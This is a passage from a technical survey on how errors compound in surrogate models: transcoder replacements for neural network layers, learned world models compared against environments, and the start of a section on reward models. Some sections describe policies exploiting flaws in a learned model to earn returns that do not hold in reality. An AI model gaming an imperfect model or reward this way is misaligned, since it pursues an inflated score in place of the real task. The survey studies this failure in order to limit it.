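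In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a transcoder-based copy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, a much higher figure. It is hard to compare with the previous one because it comes from sets of 50 prompts, one set for each stage of the process under study, and prompts that strongly favour one token leave little room for disagreement. Such a figure is also informative only if the copy runs without error corrections, which can make it agree with the original by construction.

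When Hosokawa and colleagues replaced every MLP in the single-cell model with its transcoder, cross-entropy on held-out data rose by 2.15, from 2.48 to 4.63. The probability of the correct token therefore fell by a factor of about 8.6 on geometric average. Removing the MLPs altogether raised cross-entropy to 12.67. Measured against that result, the transcoders recovered 79% of what the MLPs contribute, but deleting every MLP is so destructive that almost any imitation would score well by comparison. Hosokawa and colleagues trained their transcoders on only 60 million tokens, while Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion for the largest one they made for their 18-layer model, so more training might bring the loss closer to the original model's.

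The image generator FLUX.1[schnell] starts from random noise and removes it in four passes through the same network, each starting from the previous result. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders to replace 32 of its MLPs, one for the image and one for the text in each of the first 16 blocks. Errors can build up across these blocks within each pass, and from one pass to the next. On 512 prompts, the final image representations of the altered and original networks had an average cosine similarity of 0.784, where 1 would mean the same direction. The altered network kept the overall composition and object placement, and deviated mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The other 41 of the network's 57 blocks kept their original MLPs, so this is a milder test than a full replacement.

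### Adding the errors back

Researchers who want to explain what the original network did on a given prompt can't rely on a copy that gives a different answer half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model, which applies to one prompt only. The procedure, which Barez and colleagues also outline, has three steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record its activations, its attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on the others) and the numbers by which it rescales the stream before each module.
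2. Run the transcoders on the recorded activations, and store the error ε(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) for every layer and token.
3. Build a copy in which each MLP layer outputs ŷ(ℓ) + ε(ℓ), with attention patterns and rescaling fixed at the recorded values.

The transcoder in the first replaced layer receives the true input and makes the same error as in step 2, so adding the stored ε cancels it. The next layer therefore also receives its true input, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. With clean inputs throughout, the copy's activations and outputs match the original's exactly.

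This match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. If they output only zeros, ε would equal the whole MLP output and the copy would match just as well. A more informative measure is how much the error terms contribute. In one representative example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through the features of a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest began at error terms, which have no interpretation. When they gave a model a scrambled request for malware, which was quite unlike typical training text, error terms accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words and hid the origin of the model's refusal.

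Freezing the attention patterns has a different purpose. With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly, so researchers can add up the contributions to any feature or output. But they can't use the local model to explain why the network attended to particular tokens. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the resulting graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the network identified 1945 as correct.

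Mazur and colleagues built a similar corrected copy of the image generator, and their checks also show how sensitive the original is to small errors. They used the copy for one of the four passes and the original network for the others. In exact arithmetic the final image would not change, but the copy rounds numbers differently. The mean squared difference in the final representation was 0.000079 when they used the copy for the last pass, 0.00054 for the third, 0.0031 for the second and 0.025 for the first. If rounding introduces about the same error in every pass, the original network multiplies the root-mean-square size of a disturbance by 2.4 to 2.8 per pass. Some of the drift in the uncorrected copy would then come from the original network's own tendency to amplify errors. Better transcoders would introduce smaller errors, but the network would still amplify them.

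### Perturbing the corrected copy

A local replacement model agrees with the original only on the recorded activations. If researchers perturb both networks, the stored errors no longer exactly correct the transcoders' mistakes, and each transcoder's inputs again depend on the mistakes of earlier ones. A perturbation test is therefore a small closed-loop test that starts from the true state.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on the 18-layer model with attention frozen in both networks. They pushed the stream in a random direction, pushed it in a direction that some feature responds to, or changed the activation of an earlier feature. They then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer of the two networks. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine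 of 0.8, the squared error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however the change is scaled, so the changes were probably still about the right size at that layer.

Further on, the discrepancies compounded. The direction of the effects diverged gradually, but their size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling is the cause. The original network divides the stream by its current size, so a large disturbance also increases the divisor, which partly damps the disturbance. The local model keeps the old divisor and lacks this damping. In terms of the rollout recursion, the surrogate then has a larger Lipschitz constant than its target.

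Cross-layer transcoders with more features matched the original model's top token more often, but in the perturbation tests they matched the direction of its response slightly less well and the size clearly less well. A team that chose its transcoder by output agreement alone would therefore have picked one that responds less like the original to perturbations.

Other tests by the same researchers had better results. They used the local model to estimate how much one feature influences another, then removed the first feature in the original network and measured the change in the second. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the estimated influence and the measured change was 0.72. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and direct links between features are nearly guaranteed to agree in such experiments, so this correlation is compatible with large errors after many layers.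 The local model seems reliable for finding candidate short chains of cause and effect, but much less reliable for predicting how a change in layer 3 will affect layer 15.

Part of the difficulty is that the training loss compares outputs at the recorded inputs but does not directly constrain how the output changes when the input changes. That rate of change is the Jacobian, a matrix with one slope for each pair of input and output numbers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, the transcoder's Jacobian matched the MLP's mostly through features that are near-copies of single neurons. These features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers. The remaining features often stood for recognisable concepts, but their slopes agreed less well with the MLP's. In late layers, keeping only the most active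 neurons of the original MLP, with no training, matched its slopes at least as well as the full transcoder did. A surrogate with wrong slopes can do well on clean inputs and still pass on upstream errors differently from the original layer.

### Early and late layers in a vision model

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) measured how drift depends on which layers the surrogate replaces. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. The models in this study also have a class token, which gathers information from the patches and provides the image's final representation. The researchers used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing that representation with the text representations of the possible labels.

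They trained cross-layer transcoders on activations from the unaltered network, a method they themselves call teacher forcing. In the version with 12 layers and large patches, a transcoder with up to 128 active features per token and layer reached an average R² of 0.91 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. That is, it accounted for about 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs. In testing, they used what they call cascaded replacement. Writing x′(ℓ) for the disturbed stream, each replaced layer computes

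x′(ℓ+1) = x′(ℓ) + ŷ(ℓ)

where ŷ(ℓ) comes from features that the encoders read off x′ itself. The original network classified 61.65% of the images correctly, and the altered versions did as follows:

| Layers replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 61.39% | 61.20% |
| 7 to 11 | 61.86% | 62.08% |
| 3 to 11 | 61.69% | 54.84% |
| 0 to 11 | 61.74% | 51.12% |

Replacing the last five layers did not lower accuracy, but extending the replacement to layers 3 to 6 lowered it by about 7 points, and adding the first three layers lowered it by nearly 4 more. The quality of the individual imitations does not explain this pattern, since R² was lowest around layers 7 to 9, at about 0.86, and at least 0.96 in layer 0. Errors in early layers seem to do more damage because more of the network remains to amplify them, as the layer-by-layer version of the recursion suggests. The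 architecture also limits the damage in the last layer, where the MLP's output at the patch tokens cannot affect the classification because no attention module follows to carry it to the class token.

Replacing the MLP outputs for the class token alone was harmless at every depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this is because the class token's representation draws on many layers, which makes it less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Another reason may be that the class token still receives information from patch tokens whose MLP outputs are not replaced. Nearly clean data therefore enters at every attention module, so the loop is only partly closed.

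The drop in accuracy from full replacement varied widely. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 80.42% to 68.90% with the same type of transcoder, and to 60.26% with one that also allowed negative activations. In a CLIP model with smaller patches, the JumpReLU version had an average R² of 0.95, and accuracy fell only from 84.34% to 83.12%. Surrogates trained open-loop can therefore replace a whole 12-layer network without large drift, at least as far as classification accuracy can show.

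The experiment varies the number of replaced layers but does not run the same set of layers on clean inputs, so it cannot separate the loss due to compounding from the loss that 12 imperfect layers would cause without it.

### Swapping the protocols

An appendix to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does make this comparison. The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and fitted several kinds of surrogate to its MLPs. They trained the transcoders for this experiment end to end, using the KL divergence between the outputs of the altered and original networks as the loss instead of the layer-wise error. They trained one group of transcoders together on clean inputs, a second group together on inputs that carried the errors of transcoders in earlier layers, and a third group individually, with the rest of the network intact. Each transcoder had an average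 of 8, 16 or 32 active features.

The researchers then tested each set in its own condition and in the others. The figures are increases in cross-entropy over the original network, so lower is better:

| Surrogates | Tested as trained | Tested in another condition |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained together on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors propagate |
| Per-layer transcoders trained together with propagating errors | 0.32 at best | about 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs |
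| Per-layer transcoders trained singly | about 0.13 to 0.19 with one layer replaced | about 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| Parameter decomposition | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

An increase of 0.18 in loss lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 16% on geometric average, and an increase of 2.9 lowers it by more than 94%. The surrogates in the first row therefore look excellent in the condition they were made for but are nearly useless when they run on their own. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

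The transcoders in the first and third rows were all trained only on clean inputs, yet the jointly trained set did several times worse when all four worked together. The lack of training on disturbed inputs is therefore not the whole problem. The jointly trained set probably did worse because end-to-end training rewards only the final output. The surrogate for layer 1 can write something quite unlike the true MLP output as long as later surrogates make up for it. Because the encoders receive clean inputs during training, none of them reads that output until errors are allowed to propagate. A transcoder trained singly can't rely on later surrogates to compensate, since the layers after it are the original ones and respond to whatever it writes.

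Another result in the same paper fits this reading. Per-layer transcoders trained layer-wise from different random starting points learned similar features, with an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for end-to-end training. Training on the final output seems to constrain what each layer does much less, although the researchers are unsure how much weight such similarities deserve.

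The third row also gives a rough measure of compounding. The single-layer increases are averages over the four layers, so if the layers didn't interact, the total increase would be about four times as large, or 0.52 to 0.76. The measured increase with all four replaced is 0.56 to 0.99. If the ends of the ranges correspond, interaction between the layers made the increase about 10 to 30% larger. This effect is small compared with the loss from switching protocols in the first two rows.

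Interaction between replaced layers can even lower the total loss. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the stream at four depths of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features instead of predicting an MLP's output. With ordinary autoencoders, the loss from replacing all four layers together was much lower than the sum of the four single-layer losses, especially when few features were active. This may be because the autoencoders discard much of the same information, so the sum counts its loss more than once.

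Their alternative trains each autoencoder only on the part of the activations that a linear function of the previous selected layer cannot predict. In use, it subtracts the prediction computed from the previous reconstruction, so upstream errors that propagate as the linear function predicts never reach the encoder. On clean inputs, it preserved the network's output better at every level of sparsity. With propagating errors, it did better only at 160 or more active features, and worse at the lowest counts. A design that looks better in the open loop can therefore be worse in the closed loop, even when nobody has trained it to exploit either setting.

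### What the layer-wise transcoders were not tested for

The transcoders in the protocol swap had a different training objective from those of Ameisen and colleagues. The main text of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares parameter decomposition with ordinary transcoders, trained layer by layer on squared error. With all four MLPs replaced at once, parameter decomposition increased cross-entropy less than the transcoders did for a given number of active components. But neither that comparison nor the appendix specifies whether the ordinary transcoders received clean or error-carrying inputs. The tenfold losses in the appendix are therefore evidence about end-to-end training and do not establish that layer-wise transcoders are equally brittle.

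Layer-wise surrogates should be less brittle. Each is trained to reproduce an MLP's true output from its true input, so training doesn't reward it for correcting another surrogate's mistakes. It can still fail on disturbed inputs through ordinary covariate shift, as the vision results show.

Parameter decomposition partly avoids both problems. It writes each weight matrix of the original network as a sum of very simple matrices and, for a given input, tries to keep only those that matter. During training, the researchers switched off varying combinations of the others, chosen partly at random and partly by searching for the combination that did the most harm, so training covered many kinds of partial damage. The network that remains also keeps the original architecture and nonlinear functions. The increase in cross-entropy stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in all three conditions.

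This stability comes with a larger loss on clean inputs. The decomposition lost 0.42 there, while transcoders trained for that condition lost 0.23 with 16 active features. The decomposition is also not robust to every kind of damage. When the researchers searched longer for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components, the KL divergence from the original rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to about 25 after 160.

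### Compensation

The failure in the second row of the table is harder to explain by covariate shift than the other. Clean activations come from the original network and contain no accumulated errors, yet these transcoders did much worse on them. The researchers conclude that the transcoders had learned to correct for the systematic errors of earlier transcoders.

A network with two layers is enough to show how this happens. Let the true first layer output some number h, and let the true second layer double its input, so the network outputs 2h. The surrogate for layer 1 has a small flaw and outputs h + 0.1. If researchers train the second surrogate on this input to restore the original network's final output, it learns to double, then subtract 0.2:

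2(h + 0.1) − 0.2 = 2h

The pair has no error when it runs on its own, but on the clean input h the second surrogate returns 2h − 0.2 instead of 2h. A surrogate that had learned simply to double would be exactly right on clean inputs, but in the closed loop it would return 2h + 0.2 and look like the worse imitation. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the first error forward directly, so the second surrogate would have to subtract 0.3 to cancel the error completely.

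Closed-loop accuracy is all that matters if someone only wants a network that gives the same answers and uses less compute. But a replacement model is meant to explain the original, and a researcher who studied the second surrogate would wrongly conclude that layer 2 subtracts something. The correction also depends on the first surrogate always making the same mistake. If its error on an unusual prompt is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the compensating surrogate returns 2(h − 0.1) − 0.2 = 2h − 0.4, an error twice as large as that of the surrogate that just doubles.

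A surrogate can therefore have low drift without being mechanistically faithful, and training it on its own mistakes may reduce drift while making it less faithful. This depends on the training target. If the target were the true layer 2's output on the disturbed input, 2(h + 0.1), the second surrogate would learn to double its input.

It is not known how strongly compensation affects larger models. In the test model, at most three earlier surrogates contribute to the input of any layer. In a network with dozens of layers, later surrogates have more upstream error to correct, but each MLP does a smaller share of the computation, and the errors may be harder to predict. The result may also depend on sparsity. These transcoders had at most 32 active features on average per layer, and denser ones usually make smaller errors, which leaves less to compensate for. The researchers who ran the comparison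 had also developed parameter decomposition themselves. These caveats don't make the roughly tenfold gap in the first row likely to be an accident, but the gap could be considerably larger or smaller in a large model.

### Skipped steps

A surrogate can also be unfaithful without any compensation. Suppose that when feature A is present, layer 1 of the original network writes B into the stream, and layer 2 reads B and writes C. Per-layer transcoders have to copy both steps, because each can write only to its own layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature that detects A and writes B to the output of layer 1 and C to the output of layer 2. If B never occurs without A in the training data, both kinds of transcoder reproduce every MLP output perfectly.

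The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. If each output vector has length 1 and c times the activation is 1, two active features, one for each step, incur a total penalty of 2·tanh(1), or about 1.52. A single feature with two output vectors at right angles has a combined length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2), or about 0.89. Shortcuts for more complicated computations may need many extra features, one for each combination of inputs, but the penalty applies only to the active ones.

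An intervention would detect a perfect shortcut in a cross-layer transcoder. If researchers remove B from the stream before layer 2, the original network no longer produces C, but the replacement model still does. Changing the test protocol would not detect the shortcut, because on the training distribution the transcoder makes no errors that could propagate. Clean-input, error-propagating and single-layer tests therefore all give the same result.

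Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder showed no such mutual strengthening. If the original network does work that way, they write, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

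Merging layers is not always wrong. Several layers in a row often amplify the same feature, and one feature that writes to all of them then fairly summarizes what they do together. On a capital-city analogy, cross-layer transcoders shortened the average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, but nobody knows how much of that reduction removed repetition and how much removed real intermediate steps. To find out, researchers would need to know what the original network actually computes, which they usually don't know outside toy models.

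Shorter paths may also reduce drift, since a contribution that goes directly from layer 1 to layer 10 passes through fewer disturbed encoders. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this as one reason errors in their perturbation tests grew slightly more slowly with the largest cross-layer transcoders than with per-layer ones. In the vision model, cross-layer transcoders had no such advantage, keeping 51.12% accuracy under full replacement compared with 53.89% for per-layer ones. Where the advantage does hold, the connections that keep errors small also allow the surrogate to leave out a step.

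## World models compared with the environment they imitate

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. Researchers can check a replacement model layer by layer, but they can't put a real environment into a state that a world model imagined, so they compare whole runs instead.

Lai, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization*, write the usual test as a formula. Take a recorded run of T steps with states s(0), s(1), … and actions a(0), a(1), …. Start the model at ŝ(0) = s(0), and let it predict each ŝ(i+1) from its own ŝ(i) and the recorded a(i). Then

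error = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŝ(i) − s(i)‖², summed over i = 1 to T

Other researchers report the error at each step separately, which shows whether it grows. The model's run and the recorded run contain the same actions, so a change in the agent's behavior inside the model can't cause the gap. The first prediction starts from a true state, so its error is still an open-loop error. To measure how much error closing the loop adds at later steps, researchers can run the model again with the recorded state as input at every step, and subtract the error in this second model run from the error in the first.

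Even an accurate model can end up far from the environment it imitates if the environment amplifies small errors. Suppose the environment doubles any disturbance at each step, and the model is perfect apart from an error of one millionth at the first step. After another 20 steps the error is about 1, which makes the prediction almost useless if states differ by only a few units. When the environment is a simulator, researchers can check for this by running the simulator twice, from states that differ by the model's one-step error. If those runs separate as fast as the model and the simulator do, better modelling of later steps would hardly help. In an environment with random events, even two real runs from the same state will differ, so comparing the distributions of many runs makes more sense.

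Replaying recorded actions can also mislead. If a modelled car ends up slightly too far left, the recorded steering may take it off the road, whereas a policy that saw the modelled road would steer back. The test then overstates the drift. It can also understate the drift, because it uses only recorded actions.

### A thousand steps of Breakout

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) make one of the longest such comparisons in *Diffusion for World Modeling*. Given the last four frames and actions of an Atari game, their system, DIAMOND, generates the next frame by starting from noise and removing it in a few passes. They tested two formulations of this on Breakout. In the older one, DDPM, the network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted frame. In the newer one, EDM, the network's target shifts towards the clean frame as the noise increases. Both networks had the same architecture and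 trained on the same 100,000 frames of expert play.

The researchers then ran each model for 1,000 steps, starting from the same first frame and using the same actions as each of 400 held-out recordings, and measured the average pixel difference from the recordings. DDPM drifted less with more denoising passes, but even with ten it drifted more than EDM did with one. Alonso and colleagues trace this to the start of each frame's generation. When the input is almost pure noise, a network can predict the noise well by copying its input, which gives no information about the picture. The resulting frames are poor, and the model uses them to generate the next ones. Both models learned only from true histories, so open-loop training does not by itself determine how badly a model drifts.

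DDPM's colours shifted until the frames no longer looked like the game, while EDM's remaining drift came from the game taking a different course. Both count as error when measured by pixel difference, although a plausible game with the ball in another place may still be useful for training an agent.

Low drift did not guarantee a good training environment either. In Breakout, EDM models with one and three denoising passes drifted about equally, but an agent trained in the one-pass model scored 50.8, while one trained in the three-pass model scored 132.5. Over DIAMOND's ten best games, the mean score was 1.96 with one pass and 3.05 with three, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The one-pass results come from a single training run per game, so the difference is uncertain, and in Asterix the one-pass agent did better. Blur is a likely cause of the lower scores in some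 games. In Boxing, the opponent's moves are unpredictable, and a single pass produces an average of the possible next frames. This average has a lower expected squared pixel error than a sharp picture of one possible frame, even though it shows a position the opponent will never be in.

### Five steps of driving

More recent work measures drift in a latent state, a compact list of numbers that a model computes from its observations and predicts forward without generating images. *Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator, and compared 512 recorded trajectories with the model's rollouts from the same starting states under the same actions.

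| | First predicted step | Fifth predicted step |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of predicted and real latent states | 0.438 | 0.371 |
| Mean absolute error of predicted reward | 0.855 | 3.698 |

The variance of the predicted rewards also grew with depth. The reward error grew by a factor of 4.3 over five steps. Equal errors in the same direction would add up to a factor of 5, so there is no sign of exponential growth over this range. The penalty for a crash is 40 points, and most other rewards are near zero. A model that was otherwise exact but wrongly predicted a crash in 9% of cases would have an average error of about 3.7. The real model did assign too much probability to very negative rewards, probably because it had seen few crashes.

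Li and colleagues conclude that short rollouts are reliable, but the similarity figures only partly support this. Most of the disagreement was already present at the first step, before the model had received any of its own predictions as input. If the comparison included the part of the latent state that the model draws at random, even a perfect model would score below 1, so the low starting value would be less worrying. The trajectories also came from the buffer that supplied the model's training data, so drift may be larger on new trajectories.

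### How connections spread an error

In some environments the state is a network of connected parts, and an error in one part can spread to the others. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied simulated graphs of 50 nodes, where each node has eight numbers that change under its neighbours' influence. They proved a version of the rollout recursion in which the factor L is at most the product of the sizes of the model's weight matrices and the graph's spectral radius. The spectral radius is the largest factor by which a pattern of values can grow when each node's value is replaced by the sum of its neighbours' values. It is 2 for a chain and 49 for a graph that connects every pair of nodes.

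Dense graphs might therefore drift more. Song and Cai varied the probability that any two nodes were connected and measured the squared error after 32 steps for two kinds of model. One was a plain graph convolutional network, which combines neighbours' values with fixed weights. The other, ActionNode, represents each action as an extra node.

| Probability of a connection | Spectral radius | Error, plain network | Error, ActionNode |
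|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.00056 |
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 119 | 0.00053 |
| 0.10 | 5.9 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.00055 |
| 0.20 | 10.5 | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 0.00060 |

The plain network's error grew rapidly, as the theory allows, but ActionNode's barely changed. Of the seven types of graph, the fully connected one had the lowest median error after 32 steps, 0.00017, compared with 0.0005 for the chain. Its estimated amplification factor was about 225 per step, so the bound was far above the actual error. When the researchers disturbed models that had not already diverged, the disturbances died out. The simulator also adds random noise with a variance of 0.0001 at every step, so the better models were close to the lowest error any model could reach. Topology seems to matter mainly for models that amplify errors.

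The result changes when the model has to predict the connections as well. Write x for the error in the node values and c for the error in the connections. Each now contributes to the other:

x(t+1) ≤ L·x(t) + p·c(t) + ε₁

c(t+1) ≤ M·c(t) + q·x(t) + ε₂

With L = M = 0.9 and p = q = 0.2, each error would fade on its own, but together they can grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. On graphs with changing connections, models trained on such graphs had about one-eleventh as much error after 32 steps as models trained on fixed graphs.

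### When a policy learns inside the model

In a matched rollout, the actions come from a recording. When a planner or policy instead chooses actions based on the model's predictions, it creates a second loop. *RENEW* (2026) describes the resulting problem as model exploitation. A policy trained in an imperfect model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and use them to earn high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

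Alonso and colleagues also trained DIAMOND on recordings of people playing the shooting game Counter-Strike, and their model has a flaw of this kind. A player who jumps and then presses the key again in mid-air rises a second time, because the recordings contain too few such attempts for the model to learn that the second press does nothing. Held-out recordings would also contain few of them, so the error would hardly show up in a matched rollout. But a policy rewarded for reaching rooftops could learn to exploit it constantly. The exploit takes only a few steps, so it doesn't depend on compounding error.

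Because the policy selects actions using the model, overestimates are also easier to correct than underestimates. The policy will take an action that the model overrates, and real experience can later correct the model. If the model underrates an action, the policy avoids it and may never collect the data that would show the mistake.

Large errors in a world model can be harmless. If a model underestimates the return of every policy by 10 points, the best policy still ranks first. But if two policies would really earn 100 and 99, overrating the second by 2 points is enough to put it first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when model error reverses the ranking of policies. It compares the problem to the Lucas critique in economics, the warning that an economic policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy. It also points out that learned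 models aren't the only ones with this weakness, since robot controllers routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics.

A model can predict the average outcome accurately and still rank individual cases poorly. Song and Cai trained a graph model to predict whether simulated teams of planners, checkers and tools would complete their tasks. The mean predicted success rate was 0.442, compared with 0.437 in the simulator, but the correlation across individual cases was only 0.31. The model is therefore much less useful for choosing between teams than the averages suggest.

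The driving study offers some evidence of exploitation. DreamerV3, an established method, trained its agent entirely on model predictions. On a road about three times as long as the training road, that agent drove at 39.7 km/h and crashed 2.88 times per kilometre. Li and colleagues' agent, which learned from both real and predicted experience, drove at 25.5 km/h and crashed 1.56 times per kilometre. They suggest that the faster agent exploited errors in its model. That is plausible, but the two methods also use different learning algorithms. When Li and colleagues removed the real experience from their own method and changed nothing else, its average return fell only from 371 to 348, while DreamerV3 reached 189. The algorithm therefore probably explains much of the difference in return, and perhaps some of the difference in crashes.

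Exploitation is not inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a policy that swings up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. The paper suggests that errors had little time to build up because the planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan from the real state after every action. The comparison covered a single task, and the paper cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

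### Short rollouts from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to policy training. They first proved a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below the return predicted by running it in the model for whole episodes. The limit is too loose to be of much practical use. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step further ahead counts 1% less, a policy's return can be at most 100. Yet a model error of 0.01 per step allows a shortfall of 198, even if the policy hasn't changed since it collected the data.

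Their alternative, called branched rollouts, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for a while, and store the states it reaches.
2. Train the model on all stored data.
3. Pick stored states at random, and run the current policy in the model for k steps from each.
4. Update the policy on these short runs, then return to step 1.

An agent can thus learn a task of 1,000 steps from a model that never predicts more than a few steps in a row. Let γ be the discount factor (0.99 in the example above), r the largest possible reward, ε_π the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and ε_m the model's error on the current policy's states. Janner and colleagues measure both differences by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. After some algebra, their bound becomes

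shortfall ≤ 2r · [γ^k · ε_π/(1−γ)² + k · ε_m/(1−γ)]

The first term of the bound arises because the starting states come from an older policy, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second comes from model error and grows with every step. Adding one more step to a rollout of length k lowers the bound only if γ^k · ε_π is greater than ε_m, where ε_π is the change in the policy and ε_m is the model error. Using the model at all therefore lowers the bound only if the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the bound is lowest at 69 steps for a model error of 0.05, at 6 steps for 0.095, and at zero steps for 0.1 or more.

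An earlier version of the bound assumed that the model's error on new states could be as high as its error on old ones plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds ε_π, so the best rollout length was always zero. To test whether the assumption was too pessimistic, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and tested them on later policies without retraining. Error rose as the policies diverged, but it rose more slowly for models with more training data, and this slower growth justified rollouts of a few steps.

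Short rollouts limit exploitation as well as drift, because a policy can exploit only the errors it can reach within k steps of a real state. The mid-air jump would still be within reach. Janner and colleagues therefore also trained several models on different samples of the data and chose one at random for each prediction, so that a policy gains little from an error that only one model makes. If all the models share the error, the correction has to come from step 1, when the policy runs in the real environment and the trick fails.

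The driving study varied the rollout length. Without rollouts, the car learned to stand still and the average return was −2.6. The return peaked at 371 with 5-step rollouts and fell to 286 with 20 steps, but the agent's own estimates of future reward kept rising and were highest at 20 steps. Longer rollouts also meant a larger share of predicted data, so rollout length alone does not explain the decline.

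A policy trained this way learns about anything beyond k steps only through a value function, a learned estimate of later reward that has its own errors. It also gets no training in situations more than k steps from every stored state. If a dangerous situation takes 50 steps to develop and nobody has recorded its later stages, 5-step rollouts will never reach it. The method also needs regular access to the real environment, which removes part of the reason for having a model.

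Researchers have tried to get more from each starting state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollout length to where the model is likely to be accurate. Lai and colleagues trained a backward model, which predicts the state before a given one, alongside the forward one. They could then start in the middle of a run and generate h steps in each direction, so errors compounded over h steps rather than 2h. This lowered the measured error on two control tasks, but for a simulated four-legged robot the backward model was too inaccurate to use at the same length.

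### What a compact state leaves out

Predicting a latent state can reduce drift, because the model has fewer numbers to get wrong and doesn't have to reproduce shadows or textures. If the latent state is also discrete, the model chooses each part of it from a fixed list, so a small calculation error often leaves the choice unchanged and doesn't carry over to the next step. But an error that does change the choice can change the scene abruptly.

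Alonso and colleagues found that objects could change identity between frames in IRIS, an earlier world model that turns each frame into a few discrete tokens. In its version of Asterix, an enemy became a reward, then an enemy again, then a reward, over three consecutive frames. Only a few pixels differed, but the change matters because an agent is supposed to avoid enemies and collect rewards. Agents trained in IRIS scored 854 on this game, while agents trained in DIAMOND, which predicts pixels directly, scored 3,699.

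The models were also compared on short clips of motorway driving, using real starting frames and real actions. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, the distance from the real video was 0.058 for DIAMOND, 0.148 for the more detailed of two IRIS versions and 0.160 for DreamerV3. The latent models, IRIS and DreamerV3, didn't necessarily drift faster, since they may already lose detail when they encode and decode a single real frame.

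Drift measured inside the latent space can't reveal what the encoder has discarded. If an encoder discards the colour of a distant traffic light, the predicted latent state may match the real one exactly, whether the real light is red or green. In the extreme case, an encoder that maps every observation to the same numbers would have no drift at all. In a milder example from the driving study, the world model's loss was extremely low in the run where the car had learned to stand still, because an almost unchanging view is easy to predict.

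Some researchers, most prominently Yann LeCun, argue that reconstructing pixels wastes a model's capacity on irrelevant detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact reconstruction shouldn't be the goal, but recommends using reconstruction to find out what a compressed state fails to preserve. A more direct check would be to list the facts that matter, such as the colour of a traffic light or the distance to the next car, and test whether a simple model can still recover them from the latent state after each predicted step.

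This matters most for safety, where the decisive events may be rare or, according to the roadmap, missing from the training data, though the studies reported here come from control and games. In the driving study, the researchers used a learned model to help train a policy with penalties for crashing, but they counted the crashes in MetaDrive. A count inside the learned model could have been too high or too low. The model predicted too many severe penalties on recorded actions, but a policy trained in the model learns to avoid the crashes the model predicts, so the remaining crashes are more likely to be ones the model misses.

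## Reward models tested against a known true reward

Researchers can check a world model against recordings of the real environment, but they have no human ratings for answers that a policy has yet to write. To track a reward model's accuracy through a training run, they would have to collect new ratings at every stage, which is slow and expensive. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations in which another model provides the ratings instead of people.

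### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. This starting policy, π₁, writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. The reward model R gives each answer a single number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

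σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(R(winner) − R(loser))

The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores one point more than the loser, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 1.31 if the winner scores one point less. Only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt affect the loss, so the scores have no natural zero.

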